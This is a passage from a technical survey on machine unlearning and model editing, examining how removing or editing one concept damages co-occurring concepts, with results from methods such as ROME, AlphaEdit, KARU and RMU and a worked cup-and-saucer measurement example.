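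Five sixths of the professors in that document also appear in the other four documents, so a model retrained without it can still give almost all the facts about them. The table shows how closely answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Facts in all five documents | Facts only in a kept document |
|---|---|---|---|
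| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient difference | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 |

Every unlearning method removed less of the target than retraining did, and much more of the shared knowledge. With gradient difference, the model's score on the shared facts fell by about a third, even though the method kept training it on the other four documents, which contain all of those facts.

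The last two columns help separate the effect of similarity from the effect of appearing in the forget set. Both cover facts about invented professors of the same sort, who should be about equally similar to the forgotten ones, but only the shared facts also appeared in the forgotten document. Relative to retraining, the shared facts lost more than facts found only in a kept document under eight of the nine methods in the study. With gradient ascent, for example, the shared facts lost 48% of their score, while the others lost 38%. With RMU, both lost about 25%.

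The shared facts had also appeared in five documents instead of one, which should, if anything, have made them harder to lose. The comparison is therefore good evidence that including knowledge the model should keep in the forget set does extra damage. It doesn't test what happens to concepts that usually appear together, because the shared professors appear no more often with one forgotten professor than with another.

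Most of the damage would not have shown up on a general benchmark. The average score on six standard tests, including arithmetic and trivia, was 40.6 after retraining and between 35.8 and 40.3 after unlearning.

### Questions that mention both

A user may also ask about the target and the partner in a single prompt. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built *BLUR* partly to test this case. One prompt combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised with a question about the name of a bear's kingdom in a different series of novels. After unlearning, the model should be unable to answer the first question but still able to answer the second.

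The researchers compared the second answer with the original model's answer to the same question asked alone. The score is the share of the original answer's wording that reappears in the same order. After gradient ascent removed Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B, questions the model was still meant to answer scored 0.31 when asked alone and 0.14 in combined prompts. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after gradient ascent removed facts about famous people, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Scores dropped similarly with NPO.

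Part of this drop may come from combining the two questions in one prompt. In one example, the original Zephyr-7B-beta explains Euler's theorem quite differently when the question follows one about norovirus. Even the original model would therefore lose points on the combined prompt, and Hu and colleagues do not report how many. The example also shows damage from unlearning, since the unlearned model's answer to the combined prompt contains nothing about the theorem.

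A multiple-choice test avoids the problem of wording. It used questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, with one wrong answer replaced by a term from the forget set. In an abstract algebra question, for instance, one option became "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. Accuracy fell from 61% to 50% in a version of Zephyr-7B-beta that had unlearned hazardous biology with RMU, but it hardly changed with gradient ascent or NPO.

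RMU may be vulnerable because it scrambles the model's internal vectors whenever the text resembles the forget set, and attention can carry the disturbance to the rest of the prompt. With paired concepts, the model would then answer correctly about the partner unless the prompt also mentioned the target. Testing the model only on questions about the partner would not reveal this failure.

Of these benchmarks, *BLUR* comes closest to testing prompts that name both members of a pair. But it deliberately combines unrelated questions, so it tests concepts that appear together in a prompt, not concepts that appear together in the training data.

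### Unlearning the answer instead of the passage

If much of the damage comes from training against every word in a passage, a method could target only the words that give away the fact. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes this in a method called KARU. In the answer "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", only the title carries the fact. The paper defines a knowledge association as the model's probabilities for the next token at the point where the fact begins:

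K_θ = π_θ( · | question and answer so far )

The ideal objective is to bring K_θ as close as possible to the association in a model retrained without the target, while keeping the probability of correct answers to retained questions at or above a minimum. The retrained model isn't available, so KARU approximates this objective in three ways.

1. **Rewards for individual tokens.** The model generates answers, and a program rewards or penalises particular tokens. For a question about the target, names that carry the fact score −1, words of refusal score +1 and all other words score 0. For retained questions, the signs are reversed.
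2. **Flatter predictions.** Training also spreads the probability over more tokens where the fact would appear. The original model was much less certain about invented facts than about real ones, so uncertainty serves as a substitute for never having learned the fact.
3. **Adaptive neighbourhood sampling.** Retained examples close to the forget set appear more often in training.

The sampling weight of a retained example is

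w = 1 + β max( 0, 1 − rank / (α N) )

where N is the number of retained examples, rank is the example's position when the program sorts them by closeness to the forget set, α is the share that gets extra weight, and β sets how much. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples, α is 10% and β is 3. The closest example then has a weight of 3.97, the 50th has 2.5, and every example from the 100th onwards has 1.

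The main tests used Llama3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark for removing facts about famous people. The table compares KARU with RULE, an earlier method that gives the whole answer a single reward. PPO and GRPO are standard training algorithms. The scores measure how much of the correct answers the model still gives, so the target columns should be low and the neighbour column high. The target average combines three kinds of test, including deliberate attempts to extract the facts.

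| Version of the model | Target, average | Target, under attack | Neighbouring knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| NPO | 31.5 | 33.0 | 72.1 |
| RULE, PPO | 30.3 | 34.2 | 61.4 |
| KARU without neighbourhood sampling, PPO | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| KARU, PPO | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| RULE, GRPO | 32.5 | 41.1 | 71.9 |
| KARU without neighbourhood sampling, GRPO | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
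| KARU, GRPO | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

KARU removed more of the target than RULE did. It preserved slightly less of the neighbouring knowledge than RULE with GRPO, but more with PPO. Neighbourhood sampling raised the neighbour score by about six points with either algorithm, but it also made the target easier to extract, by 5.7 points with PPO and 2.5 with GRPO. The average for the target doesn't reflect this, because it hardly changed. Image generators show the same conflict between removing the target and preserving its neighbours.

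Even the best KARU version lost 16.5 points on neighbouring knowledge, while its score on MMLU stayed at 63%. On two other models, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, KARU again removed more of the target knowledge than RULE but preserved slightly less of the neighbouring knowledge.

The "association" in KARU links a question to its answer, not two concepts that often appear together. The method could still help preserve a concept that often appears with the target, because it can treat the same word differently depending on the question. If the target is Marie Curie, KARU would penalise the name "Pierre" in the answer to a question about her husband, but reward it in the answer to a retained question about Pierre Curie's own work. Gradient difference also trains on both kinds of question, but it would penalise every word of the answer about her husband.

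Neighbourhood sampling measures closeness by the distance between the model's internal vectors, so it may miss a partner that often appears with the target but whose vector is far from the target's. A developer could instead rank the retained examples by pointwise mutual information (PMI), or by both measures, but nobody has compared these options.

### When related knowledge gives the target away

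Keeping related knowledge can also make the removal easier to undo, because further training on related text can restore the removed concept. After gradient ascent removed Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B, Hu and colleagues trained the model on a paragraph about the character that contained none of the answers to their test. The overlap between the model's answers and the original ones rose from 0.29 to 0.49. Training on text about wizards and magic raised it to 0.35, and meaningless placeholder text had almost no effect.

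How closely the training text was related to the removed topic mattered less in the test on famous people. After gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, training on text about films and celebrities raised the overlap from 0.18 to 0.29, but text about car brands raised it to 0.27. Some of the recovery evidently comes from further training on any sensible text.

Someone may also be able to work out the missing fact without training the model further. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) tested this on LLaMA-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, unlearning greatly lowered a model's confidence that the firm B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still associated the firm with another company, Brookfield Office Properties, and still identified that company as the owner of Brookfield Place. A second language model could infer the unlearned fact from these two.

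Such inferences became harder when unlearning had badly damaged the model, because fewer of the supporting facts survived. A method can therefore seem to remove a concept more thoroughly in this test simply because it destroyed more knowledge the developer wanted to keep.

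## What happens to associated facts when one fact is edited

A model edit usually replaces a single fact. For example, a researcher might make a language model answer that Pierre Curie worked in medicine instead of physics. Facts about Marie Curie should not change, but the model uses many of the same weights for both people.

### How ROME rewrites a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Then they restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring the layer 15 vector for the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the feed-forward steps of the middle layers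 mattered much more than attention.

A feed-forward step uses two matrices. The first helps turn the subject's vector into a key, and the second, W, turns the key into a value that later layers use. (These keys and values are separate from those in attention.) Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that stores pairs of keys and values. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), writes a new pair in three steps:

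1. It computes the subject's key, k_t, as an average over short random texts that end with the subject's name.
2. It searches for a value v that makes the new answer likely but keeps the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a" close to the original ones.
3. It replaces W with

W′ = W + (v − W k_t) (C⁻¹ k_t)ᵀ / (k_tᵀ C⁻¹ k_t)

Here C, estimated from Wikipedia, measures how strongly ordinary text uses each direction among the keys. The new matrix returns exactly v for the key k_t and disturbs the other stored pairs less, in total squared error, than any other matrix that does so. The added part is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. UCE edits image generators with a similar closed-form formula.

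Multiplying W′ by the partner's key, k_p, shows what happens to the partner. Its value changes by

s · (v − W k_t), where s = (k_tᵀ C⁻¹ k_p) / (k_tᵀ C⁻¹ k_t)

so it receives a share s of the change meant for the target.

Suppose the target's key is (2, 1) and the partner's is (2, 0), where the first number represents something the two subjects share and the second something only the target has. If ordinary text uses both directions equally, s is 4/5, or 80%. If it uses the shared direction ten times as strongly, C⁻¹ shrinks that direction and s falls to 0.4/1.4, or 29%. If it uses the shared direction only a tenth as strongly, s rises to 98%. So when two subjects share something common, such as being French, the other French subjects give them some protection, but two subjects that share something unusual, such as a joint discovery, get very little. The formula for gradient ascent with a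 retain set has the same property.

Other facts about the same subject are even more at risk. GPT models read from left to right, so the key for "Pierre Curie" is the same whatever follows the name, and s is close to 1 for every fact about him. Only the choice of v protects those facts. In one of Meng and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 XL's continuation of "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" originally mentioned his wife, Marie Curie, and their research on radiation. After ROME changed his field to medicine, the continuation mentioned the physician Joseph Lister instead.

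### Early tests of neighbouring facts

To test for unwanted changes, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts to insert, each with questions about neighbouring subjects. If the edit changes one person's mother tongue from French to English, the neighbours are other people whose mother tongue is French. The neighbourhood score is the share of these questions for which the model still gives the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one. Their editing method, ROME, lowered the score from 78.1% to 75.4% in GPT-2 XL, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 40.4%.

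This result looked better than it was, because the questions never mentioned the edited subject. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) put the edited fact in front of each question. One prompt stated that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English and then asked for Montesquieu's native language. In GPT-J, the neighbourhood score after ROME fell from 79% on the original questions to 33% on the new ones. The unedited model's score also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the longer prompt lowers scores even without an edit, but the drop after ROME was more than twice as large. The stricter test is more relevant to paired concepts, because a prompt that mentions the partner will often mention the target too.

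The neighbours in both tests resemble the edited subject in one respect but may never appear with it in text. Both tests also count every change outside the edited fact as damage, even though an edit should change some other facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) separates these expected changes from damage in a benchmark called RippleEdits. The benchmark follows logical links between facts, whereas RippleBench ranks articles by closeness in meaning. The table shows the six RippleEdits tests for an edit that gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

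| Test | Example question | Should the edit affect the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince)? | Yes |
| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | No |
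| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the original model had answered correctly. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 26.5% of the logical generalisation questions and 37.6% of the relation specificity questions. The edits failed to change many facts that should have changed, and they damaged most of the subject's other attributes, as expected from the shared key.

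Stating the new fact in the prompt worked much better than editing the model's weights with ROME. For edits about popular subjects in LLaMA-7B, relation specificity was 78.0% with the fact in the prompt and 20.6% with ROME, and logical generalisation was 57.2% and 22.0%, respectively.

Editing one fact can also damage facts that have no logical link to it. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) found that edits mostly affect facts whose vectors are similar to those of the edited fact. Even the best editing method it tested severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts.

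### Predicting where an edit will spread

If two facts depend on the same weights, a change to those weights should affect both. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measure this overlap with GradSim, the cosine between two gradients:

GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(a_x | q_x), ∇P(a_y | q_y) )

Here P(a_x | q_x) is the probability the model gives to the answer a_x after the question q_x, and its gradient shows how each weight would have to change to raise that probability. GradSim correlated with how well wanted changes spread on RippleEdits, with correlations of up to 0.85 for ROME and a related method, MEMIT.

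Errors can also occur when GradSim is high. After an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The two statements had very similar gradients even though they contradict each other. A model might also answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked what language he speaks.

For facts that should stay the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. *ChainEdit* (2025), a paper on making edits follow logical rules, accordingly describes GradSim as a tool for analysing beneficial ripple effects.

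Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, 2026) did find a link between GradSim and unwanted changes. They tested five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama3-8B with 1,000 pairs of facts, each with one fact to edit and one to leave alone. The rank correlation between GradSim and the size of the unwanted change ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. Their result may differ partly because they ignored the direction of the change. A measure that keeps the direction can miss the link if some probabilities rise and others fall.

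A simpler predictor, the researchers' own measure CLaRE, did better. It is the cosine between the model's vectors for the two subjects in one middle layer, and it needs no gradients. Its correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, but these may be too high because the researchers chose the pairs to cover a wide range of changes. A second analysis, apparently of the same pairs, gave lower correlations for Llama3-8B, from 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results. The ranking of the two predictors seems more reliable than the exact values.

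CLaRE could help a developer find associations that a list of related facts would miss. In GPT-J, one cluster of closely overlapping facts covered 397 subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. But CLaRE doesn't show why two facts' vectors overlap, and Baser and colleagues did not compare the overlap with how often the subjects appear together in training data.

### Confining the edit to unused directions

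AlphaEdit, a method from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tries to prevent unwanted changes by limiting the directions an edit can use. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of facts to preserve. The program computes a projection P that removes every direction these keys use, so that P K₀ = 0. It then restricts the edit to the form ΔP, which gives

(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

The values of all the preserved facts therefore stay exactly the same, however large the edit is.

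In the earlier example, preserving the partner's key (2, 0) means that the edit can act only through the second number of the target's key. The target can still get its new value, but the change to W must be at least 2.2 times as large as it would be without this restriction. If the target's key were (2, 0.1), much closer to the partner's, the change would have to be at least 20 times as large. AlphaEdit also penalises large changes, so it might then insert the new fact only partly. If the two keys lay on the same line through the origin, AlphaEdit could not change the target at all.

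In practice, the guarantee is approximate. Developers can't list everything a model knows, so they build K₀ from 100,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts. Those facts use almost every direction at least slightly, so the program treats a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the facts use it, is below 0.01. If a partner is missing from the sample, the method protects it only in the directions it shares with the sampled facts.

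In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the main tests and extended them to more edits and newer models. The table combines both papers' results for Llama3-8B on CounterFact. Each figure is the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the desired answer to one alternative, so guessing would score about 50.

| Version of the model | Edited facts | Neighbouring facts |
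|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9 | 89.5 |
| ROME, 2,000 edits | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 65.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits, repeated | 99.3 | 69.0 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits | 69.4 | 52.9 |

AlphaEdit was clearly better than the older methods after 2,000 edits, but scores on neighbouring facts still fell by more than 20 points. After 5,000 edits, the model's scores on both edited and neighbouring facts were close to chance. GPT-J's scores also fell to about 50 on both at that point, but after 10,000 edits they had risen to 97.8 on edited facts and 62.2 on neighbouring ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether this recovery was real or an error in the evaluation.

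The method's success also depended on the model. In Qwen2.5-3B it inserted 99.8% of the new facts, and the neighbourhood score fell only from 84.0 to 80.0. In Phi-3 and Gemma-2 it inserted fewer than half, possibly because their layers are built differently from those AlphaEdit was designed for. Even edited models with good scores often produced incoherent text. The researchers could not determine whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

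### Popular answers are easier to corrupt

Earlier research found that models have more trouble learning and retaining rare facts than common ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked only at facts a model already gets right, and found that the model is more likely to lose those with popular answers when another fact is edited.

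They built a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities, covering 39 types of relation. A language model proposed the facts, and a program checked them against the public database Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they share an entity. The popularity of a fact is the number of facts in the network with the same answer, so a fact whose answer is "United States" is very popular. This count correlates only moderately with how often the answer's name appears in Wikipedia (0.41) and with how often people view its page (0.26).

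The experiments used Qwen3.5-2B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. For each update, the researchers replaced a fact's answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon for the capital of France. They trained a small set of extra weights in the attention layers rather than using ROME. The training data combined 150 questions and answers stating the false fact with 500 others meant to keep the rest of the model stable.

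They then tested up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links away, using only facts the model had answered correctly before. Across all distances, the flip rate, which is the share of these facts the model got wrong afterwards, was 38% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52% for Qwen3.5-9B, 34% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21% for Gemma-4-31B-it.

In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare answers, whether the updated fact had a popular or a rare answer.

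Zhang and colleagues also conclude that updating a popular fact spreads errors more widely, but the evidence is weaker. The pattern was clear only in Qwen3.5-9B. In a later test with ten updates of each kind and no added protection, updating rare facts caused more flips (85.1%) than updating popular ones (80.5%).

Similar names explain little of the damage. When the two entities had nearly identical names, 64% of the facts flipped, compared with about 35% when the names were dissimilar, but fewer than 1% of the pairs had nearly identical names. This check covers only spelling, whereas CLaRE measures overlap between the entities' vectors, and entities with very different names can have overlapping vectors.

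The type of question may also matter. Many popular answers are probably countries, and a model trained to give a false country for one city might start giving it for others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency of a relation may contribute to the effect.

PopAnchor, a proposed remedy, penalises changes in the model's answers to a small set of popular questions during the update. The table compares protecting these questions with protecting other sets of questions in Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are flip rates in percent, and the last two columns come from batches of 100 updates from existing benchmarks.

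| Protected questions | Zhang and colleagues' network | CounterFact | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Random | 74.7 | 76.4 | 48.3 |
| Rare answers | 71.6 | 86.3 | 69.8 |
| Similar to the updates | – | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Popular answers | 68.0 | 72.1 | 41.4 |

Protecting popular answers worked best in all three tests, but most of the facts in the first two tests still flipped. The test facts in the last two columns shared no entities with the updates, so flip rates near 90% indicate general damage to the model. These columns also can't show whether protecting similar facts helps a close partner, because they contain none.

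### When one concept is much more common

The caption counts for cups and saucers suggest that removing the more common concept should harm the rarer one more than removing the rarer one harms the common one. But Zhang and colleagues' results show that a common concept can still be harmed even when the model has seen many examples of it, so a developer who removes "saucer" should also test cups.

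The results don't show which direction does more damage, because Zhang and colleagues did not update each half of a pair in turn. Their measure also counts how many facts share an answer, not how often two concepts appear together. Researchers could count both for models with public training data. Merullo and colleagues counted co-occurrences in about a day on 900 processors and released the tool they used.

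### Replacing a fact and removing a concept

When an edit replaces a fact, the new fact determines what else should change. If an edit moves Lionel Messi to another team, his correct league is the new team's league. If a developer instead removes his team from the model, no new fact determines how the model should answer a question about his league. The tests for wanted consequences in RippleEdits therefore have no direct equivalent for removal, but the tests for unwanted consequences still apply.

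The share s in ROME's formula depends on the overlap between keys, not on the new value v. A partner would therefore receive the same share of the change if v stood for a refusal instead of a false answer, but its answers would drift in a different direction.

Removing a concept would also take many edits. ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model answers about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle. To remove the Space Needle, a developer would have to edit the facts about it and every fact that has it as the answer. For a common concept, that could take more than the few thousand edits that AlphaEdit handled well.

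The original fact might still be recoverable after an edit. ROME adds a matrix to the old weights without deleting them, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this matrix leaves a pattern that can reveal which layer and which relation someone edited. Anyone who could work out the matrix exactly could subtract it and restore the old fact.

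## How to measure damage to the partner

After AdvUnlearn erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kim and colleagues tested ten words for concepts that should have survived. The edited model scored 0.87 on "lady", 0.36 on "person" and 0.04 on "mistress". A developer who tests only one word could therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the damage to the model's ability to generate people. The choice of reference model and image classifier can change the result just as much.

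### Finding the pairs

If the training data is open, a developer can find a target's partners by counting captions and computing PMI. Qu and Xie first dropped very common words such as "the" and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "cups" counts as "cup". They also give a version of PMI for larger groups. For cup, saucer and teaspoon, it compares the frequency of captions containing all three words to the product of the words' separate frequencies.

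When the training data is secret, the developer can count concepts in the model's own images instead. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, present a tool for this called Concept2Concept. It generates K images for each of N prompts, and an object detector lists the concepts in each image. The probability that two concepts a and b appear together is then

P(a, b) = (number of images that show both) / (N K)

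The number of pairs grows quickly, so the researchers suggest picking out the important ones with support, confidence and lift, which are standard measures of association:

- support = P(a, b)
- confidence from a to b = P(a, b) / P(a)
- lift = P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) )

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 images show a cup, 50 show a saucer and 40 show both. The support is 4%. The confidence is 40% from cup to saucer and 80% from saucer to cup, so confidence depends on the direction, unlike PMI. The lift is 8, and its natural logarithm, 2.1, is the PMI of the two concepts in the images.

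The prompts need to cover more than the pair. If every prompt asks for a cup and the model always draws one, P(cup) is 1 and the lift between cups and any other object is 1, however often that object appears. Confidence still measures how often saucers appear with cups. In a similar case, Abdel Magid and colleagues found that nearly all the images Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced for "a person with a disability" showed a wheelchair. A developer who removed wheelchairs from that model would need to check whether it could still depict disabled people.

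The counts also depend on the detector. The researchers compared five detectors on about 3,000 images. Florence-2 found the most distinct concepts, while DETR, which can assign only labels from a fixed list, was of little use for finding unexpected pairs. The method does not capture artistic styles, so it could not pair Van Gogh's style with stars.

### Original or retrained model

Comparing the model after removal with the original shows the total change to the partner, and comparing it with a model retrained without the target shows how much of that change the removal method could have avoided.

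Suppose the original model draws a recognisable saucer in 90% of images, the edited model in 70%, and a model retrained without any pictures of cups in 75%. The edited model's rate is 20 percentage points below the original's, but removing the cup pictures from the training data would have caused 15 points of that drop anyway, so the editing method is responsible for the other five.

The two references differ most when the partner seldom appears without the target. In the invented caption collection, most saucer captions also mention a cup, so a model retrained without cups would probably draw saucers much worse than the original model does. Few cup captions mention a saucer, so a model retrained without saucers should draw cups almost as well as the original.

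Which method looks best can also depend on the measure. In Dolgova and Stich's main experiment, one method kept training the classifier on the photographs it was meant to keep. It then recognised 58.6% of new couches, compared with 49.6% for the retrained model. But it also still recognised 79.0% of the forgotten couches, compared with 47.4% after retraining, so its success with new couches probably came partly from photographs it should have forgotten.

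The right model to compare against depends on why the concept is being removed. If someone has asked for their data to be deleted, the retrained model is the natural choice. If a developer is removing something dangerous, the original model is more relevant, because users lose all 20 points whatever the cause. The developer might do better than the retrained model by training on new pictures of saucers without cups.

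Retraining is practical only for small models. Wybitul and colleagues, whose language models were small, trained one without biology articles and used it to decide when to stop unlearning. Once the unlearned model's loss on biology rose slightly above the retrained model's, they treated any further rise as damage to the model rather than forgetting. Even a retrained model is an imprecise standard, since its accuracy on new couches had a standard deviation of about five points across Dolgova and Stich's five runs.

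For large image generators, the only baseline left is the original model. Fuchi and Takagi note that earlier studies typically took its images as the ground truth. This is risky for concepts that usually appear together. If "cup" has been removed, a correct image of a saucer may have to differ from the original model's image, which shows a cup on the saucer. The test should therefore check what the image shows rather than how closely it resembles the original model's image. The same problem arises with language models. *What Should LLMs Forget* measures damage by how much of the original answer's wording disappears, so it also counts a correct answer in new words as a loss.

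### The CARE score

The partner score that Kim and colleagues used to test ReCARE is called the CARE score, from "co-occurring associated retained concepts". For a partner word w* and S generated images,

CARE = (1/S) Σ 1[ CLIP(x, w*) ≥ CLIP(x, w) for every w in O ]

The sum runs over the images x, and CLIP(x, w) is the similarity between an image and a word. O is a list of 80 distractors, which are object labels from the COCO photographs. The bracket is 1 if the partner matches the image at least as well as every distractor does, and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score about 0.01.

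The prompts name the partner and no other object, as in "a misty depiction of stars". To validate the score, Kim and colleagues had people look for the partner in images from several edited models. The human counts and the CARE scores correlated at 0.905 across methods and targets. The main exception was STEREO, which still produced human figures after erasing nudity, but they were often too degraded for CLIP to recognise. The researchers regard this strictness as an advantage, though it means that a low score can indicate either a missing partner or a badly drawn one.

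The distractors must be chosen carefully. COCO's standard labels include "person", which may explain some of the differences between the ten words. If "person" stayed on the list, an image of a woman could fail the test for "human" only because CLIP scored "person" higher.

The labels also include "cup". If a developer kept that label when testing saucers, the original model could lose points for every saucer with a prominent cup on it. Erasing cups from the model might then raise its saucer score even if its saucers had got worse.

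### What overall scores hide

After AdvUnlearn and MACE erased nudity, the two resulting models had almost the same CLIP score on a large set of everyday captions (0.2925 and 0.2931). But the CARE score for "person" was 0.36 for AdvUnlearn and 0.95 for MACE. Someone who looked only at the CLIP scores would have considered the two models equally good.

Overall accuracy can also hide damage to the partner in classifiers. In Dolgova and Stich's experiment, the kept couches make up only about half a percent of the kept photographs, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by about half a percentage point.

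### Checking the judge

CLIP recognises objects less well when the things that usually appear with them are missing, so its scores may suggest damage where there is none. Suppose it recognises 95% of saucers with a cup on them and 80% of saucers without one, and the original model adds a cup to 80% of its saucers. If every image contains a good saucer, the original model scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 = 92%. A perfect removal, which leaves every saucer intact but without a cup, scores 80%. The 12-point drop is due entirely to CLIP's lower recognition rate for saucers without cups.

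The developer can measure this error by showing the judge real photographs of saucers with and without cups. If the judge recognises a share s of bare saucers and wrongly reports a saucer in a share f of other pictures, then

true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

With s at 80% and f at 2%, a reported 70% corresponds to a true share of about 87%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on generated images as on photographs. The developer should check this assumption by hand on a sample.

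Wang and colleagues ran a related check on the CLIP model they used to judge their images. On labelled pictures of their five targets, it recognised 97.0% of the targets and gave false alarms in 0.55% of cases. This check covers only targets, and the developer also needs to know how well the model recognises partners on their own.

A second judge can help, though the one published comparison for CARE is hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues concluded that the ranking of methods held under SigLIP, with AdvUnlearn among the weakest, but AdvUnlearn's SigLIP score of 0.80 contradicts this. The rank correlation between the two judges, calculated across the 11 models in the table, including the original, is only about 0.26.

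The 0.80 could be a misprint for 0.08, which would put AdvUnlearn last, as the text implies, and raise the rank correlation to about 0.66. The paper contains other inconsistencies. The CLIP-based scores for UCE, MACE, RECE and FMN in this table differ from those in the main results, by as much as 0.13 for RECE. In another table, AGE's CARE score is 0.56 instead of 0.79, and 0.56 is AGE's value on a different measure in the main results. These inconsistencies don't prove that the 0.80 is a misprint, so the claim that the ranking holds for both judges remains unsupported.

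SigLIP also missed the person in about half of the unedited model's images, so it is a poor way to detect whether editing has removed the person. Before using a second judge, the developer should confirm that it recognises the partner in images from the original model and in real photographs.

Object detectors are another option, but they can also disagree. When Abdel Magid and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts professions, they found women in 19.6% of the images, compared with 31.6% in the earlier study. They think the likely cause is that many images showed no detectable person.

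### A worked example

A test of an erasure method on cups and saucers needs all four kinds of prompt. It should also run in both directions, erasing "cup" from one copy of the model and "saucer" from another.

The measurement also needs controls that are similar to the target but seldom appear with it. When erasing "cup", the developer looks for an object whose text vector is as close to "cup" as the vector for "saucer" is, but whose PMI with "cup" is near zero. Suppose "flowerpot" qualifies, and "frisbee" is the equivalent control for "cup" when the target is "saucer".

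Each control should also start from about the same score as the partner it matches, because Bui and colleagues found that almost any erasure damages concepts that the model draws unreliably.

The developer then adjusts the strength of each erasure until the target appears in 5% of the images generated from prompts for it. Without this step, a method can appear to spare the partner only because it barely erases the target. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the FMN method kept people at 0.95, but nudity still appeared in 33% of images, barely less than the original model's 35%.

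The table shows invented results, in percent, for 400 images per prompt type. The judge has passed the checks described above.

| Prompt | What counts | Original | "Cup" erased | "Saucer" erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a cup" | A cup | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| "a saucer" | A saucer | 90 | 70 | 5 |
| "a cup on a saucer" | The kept object without the target | – | 62 | 88 |
| "a flowerpot" | A flowerpot | 90 | 82 | – |
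| "a frisbee" | A frisbee | 95 | – | 91 |
| "a dog on a lawn" | A dog | 98 | 97 | 97 |

Erasing "cup" lowered the score for saucers by 20 points and for flowerpots by 8. Flowerpots' similarity to cups can explain their loss, so the estimated effect of the pairing is the remaining 12 points. Erasing "saucer" lowered the score for cups by 5 points and for frisbees by 4, which leaves an estimated effect of 1 point.

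Each percentage p comes from n images and has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The 12-point effect combines four percentages, so its variance is the sum of theirs:

(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 400 ≈ 0.00134

The square root is 3.7 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin of error, so the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 19 points. The effect in the other direction has an interval of −4 to 6 points, so it could well be zero. The difference between the directions is 11 points, with an interval of 2 to 20.

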